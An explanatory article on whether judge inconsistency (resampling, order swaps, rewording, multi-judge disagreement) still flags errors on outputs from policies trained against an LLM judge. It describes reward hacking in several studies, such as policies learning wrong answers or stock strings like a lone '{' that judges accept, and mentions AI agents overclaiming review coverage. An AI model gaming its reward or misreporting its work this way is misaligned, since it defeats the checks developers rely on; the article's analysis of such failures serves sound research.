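# Whether judge inconsistency still flags errors on outputs optimized against the judge

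## What is a judge's inconsistency, and how is it used to flag errors?

An AI judge is a model that scores or accepts the outputs of another model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and, increasingly, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, because a judge costs far less than a human grader and works without reference answers. Judges make mistakes and are also inconsistent. A judge may accept an answer once and reject the same answer the next time, and two judges may disagree. Inconsistent verdicts are more likely to be wrong, so inconsistency can flag errors when there are no reference answers. People usually set the flag using ordinary responses, which come from models that were not optimized against the judge. It is much less clear whether the flag still works on outputs from a model trained to score well with that judge.

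In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, for example, Wang (2026) trained small language models on grade-school maths problems with another language model as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and had to reply Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. Before training, Wang set the passing score so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions, then kept both the judge and the passing score fixed during training. One problem asked how many pictures three people had drawn altogether. At training step 57, the model correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, nearly five times the size of the model it was grading, accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

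Suppose that before training, someone had added a flag that asks this judge for its verdict five times and marks the verdict as doubtful if the replies differ. They could have used the answer key to check how many of the judge's errors on the untrained model's solutions the flag caught. Wang was measuring how fast and how deeply training fools a judge, not testing flags, so we don't know whether the flag would have fired on the 31. Perhaps the judge was close to rejecting the solution and one reply in five would have been No, or perhaps it would have accepted the wrong sum every time.

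### Judge, policy and gold label

The judge here is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade. The other common kind of judge is a reward model, which learns from human preference data to score responses numerically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Lambert calls the score "at best a proxy" for what the developers want.

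The policy is the model being trained. An optimized output is one that someone selected, or trained the policy to produce, because it raises the judge's score. Checking the judge's verdict on such an output requires a gold label, which is the correct verdict from a source independent of the judge. In maths, the label can come from an exact-match check on the final number. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls such a check a hidden anchor because the judge has no access to it and training doesn't use it. Gold labels make it possible to compute the judge's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge that passed the 31 pictures had a false acceptance rate of 22% on the policy's answers before training.

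### Two ways to optimize against a judge

Best-of-n needs no training at all. The policy draws n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. This is already real pressure on the judge. If a judge accepts 22% of wrong answers, and acceptances were independent, it would pass at least one of sixteen wrong answers about 98% of the time. (Answers to the same question resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower.)

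Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Wang used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares answers within a group. For each question the policy writes several answers, eight in Wang's runs, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

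Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If the judge gives six of the eight answers a 1 and two a 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. The formula doesn't use the gold label, so when all eight answers are wrong, the policy still moves toward whichever the judge scored highest.

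Developers often add a brake, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the policy from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

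where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. GRPO in its original form puts the penalty directly into the training loss. Wang left it out, so nothing in the objective held the policy near its starting point.

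### Flags that vary one judge

The simplest inconsistency flag comes from running the same judge on the same prompt and answer several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) summarizes the results as a flip rate, the share of tries that do not support the most common verdict. For example, forty verdicts for answer A and ten for answer B give a flip rate of 20%. Two OpenAI judges, each comparing 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times, had an average flip rate of 13.6%. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so that figure combines sampling noise with any effect of answer order.

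It helps to see what repeated sampling measures. If a judge replies Yes with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that $k$ tries don't all agree is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

For five tries this is 67% when $p$ is 0.8 and 5% when $p$ is 0.99, so the flag is a rough measure of the judge's confidence. Where the developer can see the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible replies, a single call can measure that confidence instead. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) treats the two methods as alternatives, using the probabilities for judges whose internals are open and repeated tries for judges behind an interface. The two methods give much the same result for a judge that replies in one word. But if a judge reasons in writing first, its reasoning can vary from try to try, and the probability of the last word in one try doesn't capture that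 variation.

A second flag comes from swapping the order of the answers. It applies only to judges that compare two answers, so it would not work for Wang's judge, which graded one solution at a time. Many judges that compare answers favour one position, typically the first. The crude version flags a judgement if the judge's choice changes with the order. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a finer version. They average the judge's probability of preferring answer A across the two orders and compute the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.69 when the average is one half. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 in both orders, the entropy is 0.33. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the swap, the average is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum.

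The third flag is a verdict that changes when the grading prompt is reworded. Yagubyan wrote two grading prompts with the same meaning and found that the majority verdict differed between them in 5 of 20 cases. The grading instructions can also be changed more substantially, for instance by asking for a stricter standard or for evidence before the verdict. A changed verdict is then harder to interpret, because the right answer may be different under a stricter standard.

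### Flags that compare several judges

For reward models, the usual flag is the spread of scores across an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained alike, for example on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose four models score one response 2.1, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1, and another 3.5, 0.4, 2.9 and 1.6. Both responses average 2.1, but the standard deviation is 0.07 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the second is flagged. Models trained on the same data can also learn the same mistakes, which *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives as part of the reason ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't end it.

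The remaining flag is disagreement with judges from other model families, such as the three in Zhou's panel (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). It is used in the hope that models from different developers have different weaknesses. A common measure of this disagreement is vote entropy, which is zero when the panel is unanimous and highest when it splits evenly.

A panel of judges adds less the more its members' errors coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges are equivalent to $10 / (1 + 9 \times 0.21)$, or about 3.5, independent ones, which matches the figure they report. They found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including models from different providers.

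### Measuring how good a flag is

Flag recall is the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct verdicts that are flagged. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the flag fires on 120 of the wrong verdicts and 160 of the correct ones. Recall is then 60% (120 of 200), and the false-alarm rate is 20% (160 of 800). Of the 280 flagged verdicts, 43% are wrong, compared with 11% of the 720 unflagged verdicts, which a developer would go on to trust.

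The last two percentages depend on how often the judge errs, but the first two need not. If recall stays at 60% and false alarms at 20%, but 500 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the flag fires on 300 wrong verdicts and 100 right ones. The flag seems to have improved because 75% of flagged verdicts are now wrong, but the error rate among unflagged verdicts has risen from 11% to 33%. Anyone comparing a flag before and after training should therefore look at recall and false alarms first, then separately check how often unflagged verdicts are wrong.

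Recall and false alarms both depend on how much inconsistency is needed to flag a verdict. Lowering this threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict shows more inconsistency than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Random flagging scores 0.5 and a perfect flag scores 1. If the flag in the example is binary, its AUROC is 0.70.

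To use a flag, a developer must pick a threshold. In threshold calibration, the developer collects verdicts on ordinary responses with gold labels, then looks for the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target. A verdict is accepted if it is unflagged, whatever the judge decided about the answer. *SCOPE* applies this rule by adding up a score over the accepted verdicts. With a target of 10%, each correct verdict counts −0.1 and each wrong one counts +0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. A hundred accepted verdicts may therefore contain nine errors but not ten. The flag in the example would fail, with 80 errors among 720 accepted verdicts, and the developer would need a stricter threshold that flags more verdicts.

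The rule provably keeps the error rate within the target on average if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that they could have come from the same pool. Badshah and colleagues list "strategic model behaviors" among the things that may weaken this guarantee. Training a policy against the judge is an obvious way this could happen, whether or not the policy's behavior counts as strategic.

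### Erratic judges and stably wrong ones

All of these flags detect instability rather than error. Repeated sampling can flag a judge that is wrong on only some tries, but it will miss one that gives the same wrong verdict each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives an example with two small judges that scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3%, against 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, yet its scores tracked human ratings less closely. On mathematics, their correlation with human ratings was only 0.03, against 0.51 for Qwen's.

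How consistent a judge looks also depends on what is varied between runs. A judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdict a hundred times if the order is fixed, but will reverse it when the answers are swapped. A panel of judges can have a similar problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a comparison in which every judge chose answer A while the gold label was B. Vote entropy was zero, so a flag based on votes could not catch the error. But the item got the highest possible score on the paper's measure of sensitivity to answer order, and a flag that combined the two measures would have sent it to a human.

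In a panel of judges, an error is judge-specific if the other judges do not make it and shared if they all do. A second judge can expose a judge-specific error even when the first judge makes it consistently. If every judge makes the same error in either order and under any wording, there is no disagreement for an inconsistency flag to detect, and only a gold label will reveal the error.

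## How well does inconsistency flag errors on ordinary responses?

Studies that check verdicts against gold labels generally find that inconsistent verdicts are wrong more often than consistent ones. The difference is moderate. On ordinary responses, most inconsistency flags have an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is random, and many errors show no inconsistency.

### Asking one judge again

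The order-swap flag has the simplest test. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) showed four small open-weight judges 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each in both orders. JudgeBench has a reference verdict for each pair. Depending on the judge, the choice changed between orders on 32% to 50% of pairs. The judge's first verdict matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs where its choice held and 47–51% of pairs where it changed.

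That second range was almost bound to come out as it did. If a judge picks answer A in one order and answer B in the other, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy on flipped pairs averages 50% across the two orders however good the judge is. The flag's value depends entirely on how often the stable verdicts are right, and for these judges roughly a third of them were wrong.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports results for repeated sampling with GPT-4.1-mini judging whether a source text supports a claim. The judge reasoned through each case five times, and agreement among the five tries served as the confidence score. The score's AUROC was 0.65 on news summaries and 0.58 on fact-checking against Wikipedia, with 500 cases of each.

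The probability of the judge's final answer did worse, at 0.37 and 0.52. The judge wrote out its analysis before the verdict, and by then the probability was above 0.999 in at least 99% of cases, which left almost nothing to rank. So a single call is a poor substitute for repeated tries with a judge of this kind. (An AUROC of 0.37 means that the judge was, if anything, more confident when it was wrong.)

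Qi and colleagues also looked for inconsistency within a single written judgement, such as a step that finds no evidence for a claim followed by a verdict that the source supports it. They fitted a small classifier to such signs using labelled cases. It scored 0.74 on the fact-checking cases, compared with 0.58 for five tries, but was only slightly better on the summaries, at 0.67 compared with 0.65.

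### Judges that hardly vary

Resampling can only flag verdicts that vary, and some judges vary little. Developers often run judges at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable next word every time. The verdict should then never change, but it sometimes does when the model runs on a cloud service, perhaps because of rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing.

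In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges at temperature zero, ten times each on identical inputs, and measured how often two runs gave different verdicts. On 5,000 comparisons built from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs differed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, the rates were 0.24% and 9.71%, so Sonnet's rate was about 40 times Haiku's on both. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, in which the provider returns a stored reply instead of computing a new one, and this may explain part of the difference.

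Ayyagari did not check whether the verdicts were correct, and a more consistent judge can be less accurate, as LLaMA-3-8B was in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. But the counts limit how many errors a resampling flag could catch, because its recall cannot exceed the share of verdicts that vary divided by the share that are wrong. Haiku's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on only about 19 of the 5,000 comparisons. If Haiku was wrong on 20% of the 5,000, or 1,000, a flag that fires on any change would catch at most about 19 of those errors, a recall below 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed on 12.5% of the comparisons, or 625, so at the same error rate the flag's recall could be as high as 63%, but only if every verdict that changed was wrong.

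The four judges in the order-swap experiment ran at temperature zero on the researchers' own hardware. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdicts changed. Swapping the two responses in each pair changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Flagging verdicts that changed on resampling would therefore have caught none of these judges' errors, even though they were wrong on about 40% of pairs.

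A developer with such a judge can vary the input instead, or raise the temperature. At temperature 1, Yagubyan found flip rates above 20% on eight of 29 questions for each judge. Those questions compared closely matched answers, though, and a strong judge may give consistent verdicts on other material even when its replies can vary. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports eight times each. The reports came from AI agents that had not fully reviewed the files assigned to them. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. Most of the other 69 required a fine distinction between claiming complete coverage and merely failing to mention the gap. Flagging inconsistent verdicts would miss any error among the 705 reports on which the judge agreed with itself.

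### Asking several judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLM judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge labeled whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the most common choice of 100 human annotators. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681 pairs, the majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time.

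So dissent is informative, but unanimity is much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. Kohli calculates that if the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were. By the standard formula for correlated errors, the nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A dissent flag would still have fired on 22 of these, because the task has two wrong labels and the judges split between them. If judges can only answer Yes or No, they always agree when they are all wrong, so the flag would miss every such error. Some of the 51 errors are also debatable, because 36 came from the third of the items on which the human annotators disagreed most.

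Labelling sentence pairs differs somewhat from judging a model's output, so Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. More recent judges are no more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench pairs. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

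Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8, but those models were only 66% accurate on average, so they would also dissent from many correct verdicts.

A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative. On 84 pairs where one decision model was most confident in a wrong answer, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that answer on other pairs with the same criterion and label.

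### Combining the signals

Votes discard much of what a panel's replies contain. Ba and colleagues try to recover some of it with a risk score called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), which needs no gold labels. They start from the probability $p_{ijc}$ that judge $j$ prefers answer A on item $i$ under condition $c$, which may be the original prompt, a swapped order or a changed grading rubric. They then fit the model

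$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on the item, $a_j$ is how closely judge $j$ follows it, and $b_j$ is that judge's general lean toward A. The terms $\delta_c$ and $\kappa_{jc}$ are the effects of the condition on the whole panel and on judge $j$ in particular, and $\varepsilon_{ijc}$ is noise. Ba and colleagues can use the fitted model to predict each judge's preference on an item from the other judges' replies alone.

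The score combines three signals. $U$ is the uncertainty of the average prediction. $C$ is the cross-entropy between each judge's actual probability and the predicted one, which is high when a judge is confident of something the rest of the panel does not support. $S$ is how far the preferences shift when the order or the rubric changes. Each signal becomes a percentile $z$ among unlabelled reference items, and

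$$\mathrm{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\big]^{1/3}.$$

On one item, for example, four of five judges chose the wrong answer. The signals were at 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gives a score of 0.955. That score would send the item to a human despite the 80% agreement.

Ba and colleagues tested SCUR with panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks, covering human preferences, hallucination detection, multiple-choice questions and instruction following. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 and averaged 0.70. Two much simpler flags came close, with predictive entropy (the entropy of the panel's average probability) averaging 0.67 and vote entropy averaging 0.63. Two of the benchmarks had no swapped orders or changed rubrics, so SCUR ran without $S$ on them.

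Averaged over the five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong on 27% of items. If a developer kept only the half of the items that vote entropy ranks as safest, 20% of those verdicts would be wrong. Ranking by predictive entropy instead would lower the error rate to 17%, and ranking by SCUR would lower it to 15%.

When at least 80% of the judges agree, their votes provide little information about errors, but SCUR still had the highest average AUROC of the five methods on every benchmark. In a stricter test, Ba and colleagues compared only items with the same vote pattern, where the same judges had chosen the same answers. Vote entropy is identical for such items, so its AUROC is 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.69 and predictive entropy 0.61, so the probabilities and the changed conditions provide information about errors beyond what the votes provide. Results varied more between benchmarks on items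 where the panel's average probability favoured one answer by at least 0.8. SCUR reached 0.68 on Chatbot Arena, the human-preference benchmark, but only 0.54 on LLMBar, a test of instruction following.

### Errors that survive every rewording

The clearest count of consistent errors comes from models answering questions, not judging answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova had GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer financial exam questions and do calculations over company tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. A consistency score of 1 means the model gave the same answer to the original and all its variants.

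Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 were wrong, and 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of 0.8 or more. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Answers with lower consistency had about 8 times the odds of being wrong (34% were wrong, against 5.8% of the consistent answers), but most errors were still consistent because there were nearly nine times as many consistent answers. A stricter threshold would barely help, since more than half of the errors remain even when only perfectly consistent answers are accepted.

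It isn't clear that judges make consistent errors in the same proportion. A result by Krumdick and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, is one reason to expect many such errors. Without a reference answer, judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. A judge that reliably gets a sum wrong may just as reliably accept the same wrong answer from another model.

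Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights, and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. In all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Agreement among answers still predicted correctness well, but its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on those problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks.

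This evidence is also about answering questions, not judging answers. It applies only loosely to a Yes-or-No judge, because each question has only one possible wrong verdict, so any two wrong verdicts match. But Kohli found a similar effect in actual judges. When the nine judges reasoned step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel went from being equivalent to 2.18 independent votes to 1.94.

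### The starting point in recall and false alarms

Three of these experiments give enough detail to calculate how a simple flag would have performed. The order-swap row is approximate because it uses the midpoints of the published accuracy ranges and the four judges' average flip rate.

| Flag | Recall | False-alarm rate | Error rate, all | Error rate, unflagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
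| Choice changes with answer order (Shaik and colleagues) | 49% | 34% | 42% | 36% | 0.58 |
| Any dissent among nine judges (Kohli) | 90% | 60% | 28% | 9% | 0.65 |
| Consistency below 0.8, answering only (Zhang and colleagues) | 40% | 7% | 9% | 6% | 0.66 |

The dissent flag has far higher recall than the financial one because it flags 68% of all items, while the financial one flags 10%. Their AUROCs are almost the same.

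An AUROC averages over different kinds of errors. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose results Althoubi summarizes, drew fifteen answers per question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. A detector based on how much the answers varied in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the repeated ones. Inconsistency is therefore a useful but partial signal of error before any optimization, and its usefulness depends on what share of the errors vary.

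## Why might training against a judge change what its inconsistency means?

An inconsistency flag can catch only errors that vary, and training a policy against a judge can change how many of the judge's errors vary. The judge evaluates the policy's answers, so its inputs and errors change as the policy changes. Whether the new errors vary more or less than the old ones depends on how the developer builds the reward, and theory predicts opposite effects for different flags.

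### Why disagreement tracks error before training

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. The two classifiers in a pair disagreed about new images nearly as often as either one was wrong, and the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so they could estimate the error rate from unlabeled images.

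They also proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble formed by training a great many classifiers is calibrated. An ensemble is calibrated if, whenever a share $p$ of its classifiers choose a label, that label is right in a share $p$ of such cases.

The same arithmetic works for a judge that grades one answer several times. If it accepts an answer with probability $p$ on each independent try, the formula for repeated sampling gives the chance that two tries disagree:

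$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

If the judge is calibrated, a share $p$ of the answers it accepts with probability $p$ are correct. A single verdict on one of these answers is wrong if the judge accepts a wrong answer, with probability $p(1-p)$, or rejects a correct one, with probability $(1-p)p$. The error rate is therefore $2p(1-p)$, the same as the disagreement rate. Both are 0.48 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.095 at $p = 0.95$.

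Only the second half of that argument needs calibration. Suppose a policy has learned to write a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts 95% of the time. Two verdicts on such an answer disagree only 9.5% of the time, but each verdict is wrong 95% of the time. Verdicts from a judge that is right 95% of the time would disagree just as often, so the disagreement rate no longer indicates the error rate.

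Calibration is known to be fragile. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested classifiers on a collection of images related to the one they were trained on. Calibration was markedly worse on the new collection, and on both collections it worsened as disagreement rose. They also point out that checking calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues had found that disagreement still roughly equalled error after some changes of material, such as between certain pairs of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but not after others. Those changes were unrelated to the classifiers' weaknesses, whereas a policy in training moves toward whatever the judge scores highly, so there is less reason to expect calibration to hold.

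### Rewarding acceptance favours consistent verdicts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from automated checks. With a fixed checker that returns 1 or 0, the training objective is the average probability that the checker accepts the policy's response, so an accepted wrong answer counts as much as an accepted correct one. If the judge's verdicts are random, the average reward for an answer is its acceptance probability $p$. An answer with $p = 0.95$ then earns more on average than one with $p = 0.6$, whether or not either is correct.

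Training against a judge can reduce its average inconsistency on wrong answers even if the judge itself doesn't change. In the simplest model of policy optimization, the probability of each answer grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. If two wrong answers start out equally common and the judge accepts them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.95, the odds in favour of the second grow as $e^{0.35t}$, reaching about 33 to 1 at $t = 10$. Over the same period, the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same answer falls from 0.29 to 0.11.

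If training raises $p$, the probability that the judge accepts a given wrong answer, inconsistency also flags a smaller share of the judge's errors. After the judge has accepted a wrong answer once, the probability that it will reject it on a second try is $1-p$, which is 40% at $p = 0.6$ and 5% at $p = 0.95$. With four further tries, the probability of at least one rejection is $1-p^4$, or 87% and 19% respectively.

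Average disagreement can be misleading here. Disagreement, $2p(1-p)$, peaks at $p = 0.5$, so if a wrong answer starts at $p = 0.1$ and training raises $p$, disagreement rises at first and falls only later. A developer who tracked only the disagreement rate might conclude early in training that the flag was becoming more sensitive, even though recall on accepted errors, $1-p$, falls throughout.

The form of the reward affects how hard training pushes toward high $p$. Wang rewarded the policy with a graded score, a rescaling of the judge's relative preference for Yes over No. Under such a reward, an answer scores higher if it strengthens that preference, even when the verdict is already Yes. GRPO keeps up this pressure when scores are close together, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If half a group scores 0.60 and half 0.95, the advantages are −1 and +1, and they are the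 same if the halves score 0.90 and 0.95. Rewarding a single randomly sampled verdict gives the same incentive on average, but with more noise.

A single deterministic verdict should exert less of this pressure. A judge at temperature zero replies Yes whenever Yes is the more likely reply, so an answer with $p = 0.55$ gets the same reward as one with $p = 0.99$. If the judge accepts all eight answers in a group, their rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from them. Some pressure remains, because a policy whose answers have $p$ just above 0.5 will sometimes produce one that the judge rejects. This is an inference from the form of the reward, not a measured result. If it is right, the flag may keep more of its recall after training on hard verdicts than after training on graded scores, provided the developer then resamples the judge at a higher temperature.

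### Do policies really prefer the errors that repeat?

The closest experimental test is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on arithmetic using an exact checker with a fault deliberately built in. One version accepted any output containing the word "python". When the fault fired every time, a Qwen model learned to write useless code and ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the same fault fired 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen run began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault and learned almost as well as with the sound checker.

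So in this setting the policy learned the error that a repeated check would never have caught, rather than the one it would have caught most easily. But a correct answer always earned the full reward, so a trick that worked only half the time was a poor alternative. On questions that a policy can hardly ever answer correctly, such a trick may be the best option.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report a related pattern with real LLM judges that compared answers with a reference. Their policies learned to submit stock strings, such as a lone "{", instead of solutions. The first string to become common usually had the highest product of how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. In six runs a second string became common later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group,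 so once one trick fills most of a group, only a trick with a higher acceptance rate can beat the group's average. Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance across different problems, not across repeated tries on one problem, so their results support the argument only indirectly.

Some errors should be impossible for the policy to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors, which do not depend on how the response is written, from systematic ones, which do. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If false acceptances and false rejections are both random, the average reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a correct one. With rates of 20% and 10%, for example, wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and correct answers 0.9. Writing a wrong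 answer differently does not raise its average reward, so the policy has nothing to exploit. The errors only shrink the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7.

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while false acceptances that a policy could learn to trigger made performance stall or collapse. Resampling detects errors that come and go on identical input, and training can't amplify those errors if they are equally likely on all wrong answers. The errors that training amplifies are tied to features of the answer, which are still present when the judge scores it again, so resampling may miss them.

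The effect also depends on what the developer varies during training. If a judge compares two answers and the reward always uses the same order, the policy gets no extra reward for answers that would also win in the other order, so a verdict that flips when the order is swapped might still help flag errors. Averaging the reward over both orders would remove that protection. (This too is inference.) In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) offer a parallel from a model's own answers. They trained a language model on moral dilemmas in a tournament where it judged pairs of its own arguments. On outside benchmarks, the trained model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it remained prone to sycophancy and to changing its answer when the question was reframed. They conclude that training can improve consistency under reordering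 without improving the judgement that consistency is supposed to indicate.

### Several judges: shared and judge-specific error

A panel needs a different analysis, because its members can disagree even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that judge $j$ gives a response as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j.$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is the judge's general leniency on that prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the response. Leniency shifts every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it cannot change which of them wins. The error can. In their simplest model it has two independent parts,

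$$e_j = c + u_j,$$

where $c$ is a shared error, common to the whole panel, and $u_j$ is specific to judge $j$. Both average zero over the responses that the policy produces for that prompt.

Suppose there are $J$ judges and the developer averages their scores. The average error is $\bar{e} = c + \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the judge-specific parts. Averaging $J$ independent errors divides their variance by $J$ but does nothing to $c$, so

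$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Now take disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar{r})^2.$$

True quality and shared error appear in every score and in the mean, so they cancel. If the judges are equally lenient, $r_j - \bar{r}$ is just $u_j - \bar{u}$, which has variance $\mathrm{Var}(u)(1 - 1/J)$. Expected disagreement is therefore

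$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error is missing from this formula, and it is the part that averaging cannot remove.

If four judges' errors each have variance 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.65, the shared part of each error has variance 0.65 and the judge-specific part has variance 0.35. The panel's average error then has variance 0.65 + 0.35/4 = 0.74, and expected disagreement is 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.26. If the correlation were 0.21, the variance of the average error would drop to 0.41 and disagreement would rise to 0.59, so the panel's average would be more reliable even though its judges disagreed more than twice as much.

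A correlation of 0.65 is not far above the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for frontier judges' verdicts. Afrin and Shihab obtained about 0.65 when they fitted the model to the scores of two real reward models.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

If four judges score a response 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.0, its quality could be 8, with the judges nearly right, or 5, with all four overrating it by about 3. Their disagreement is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

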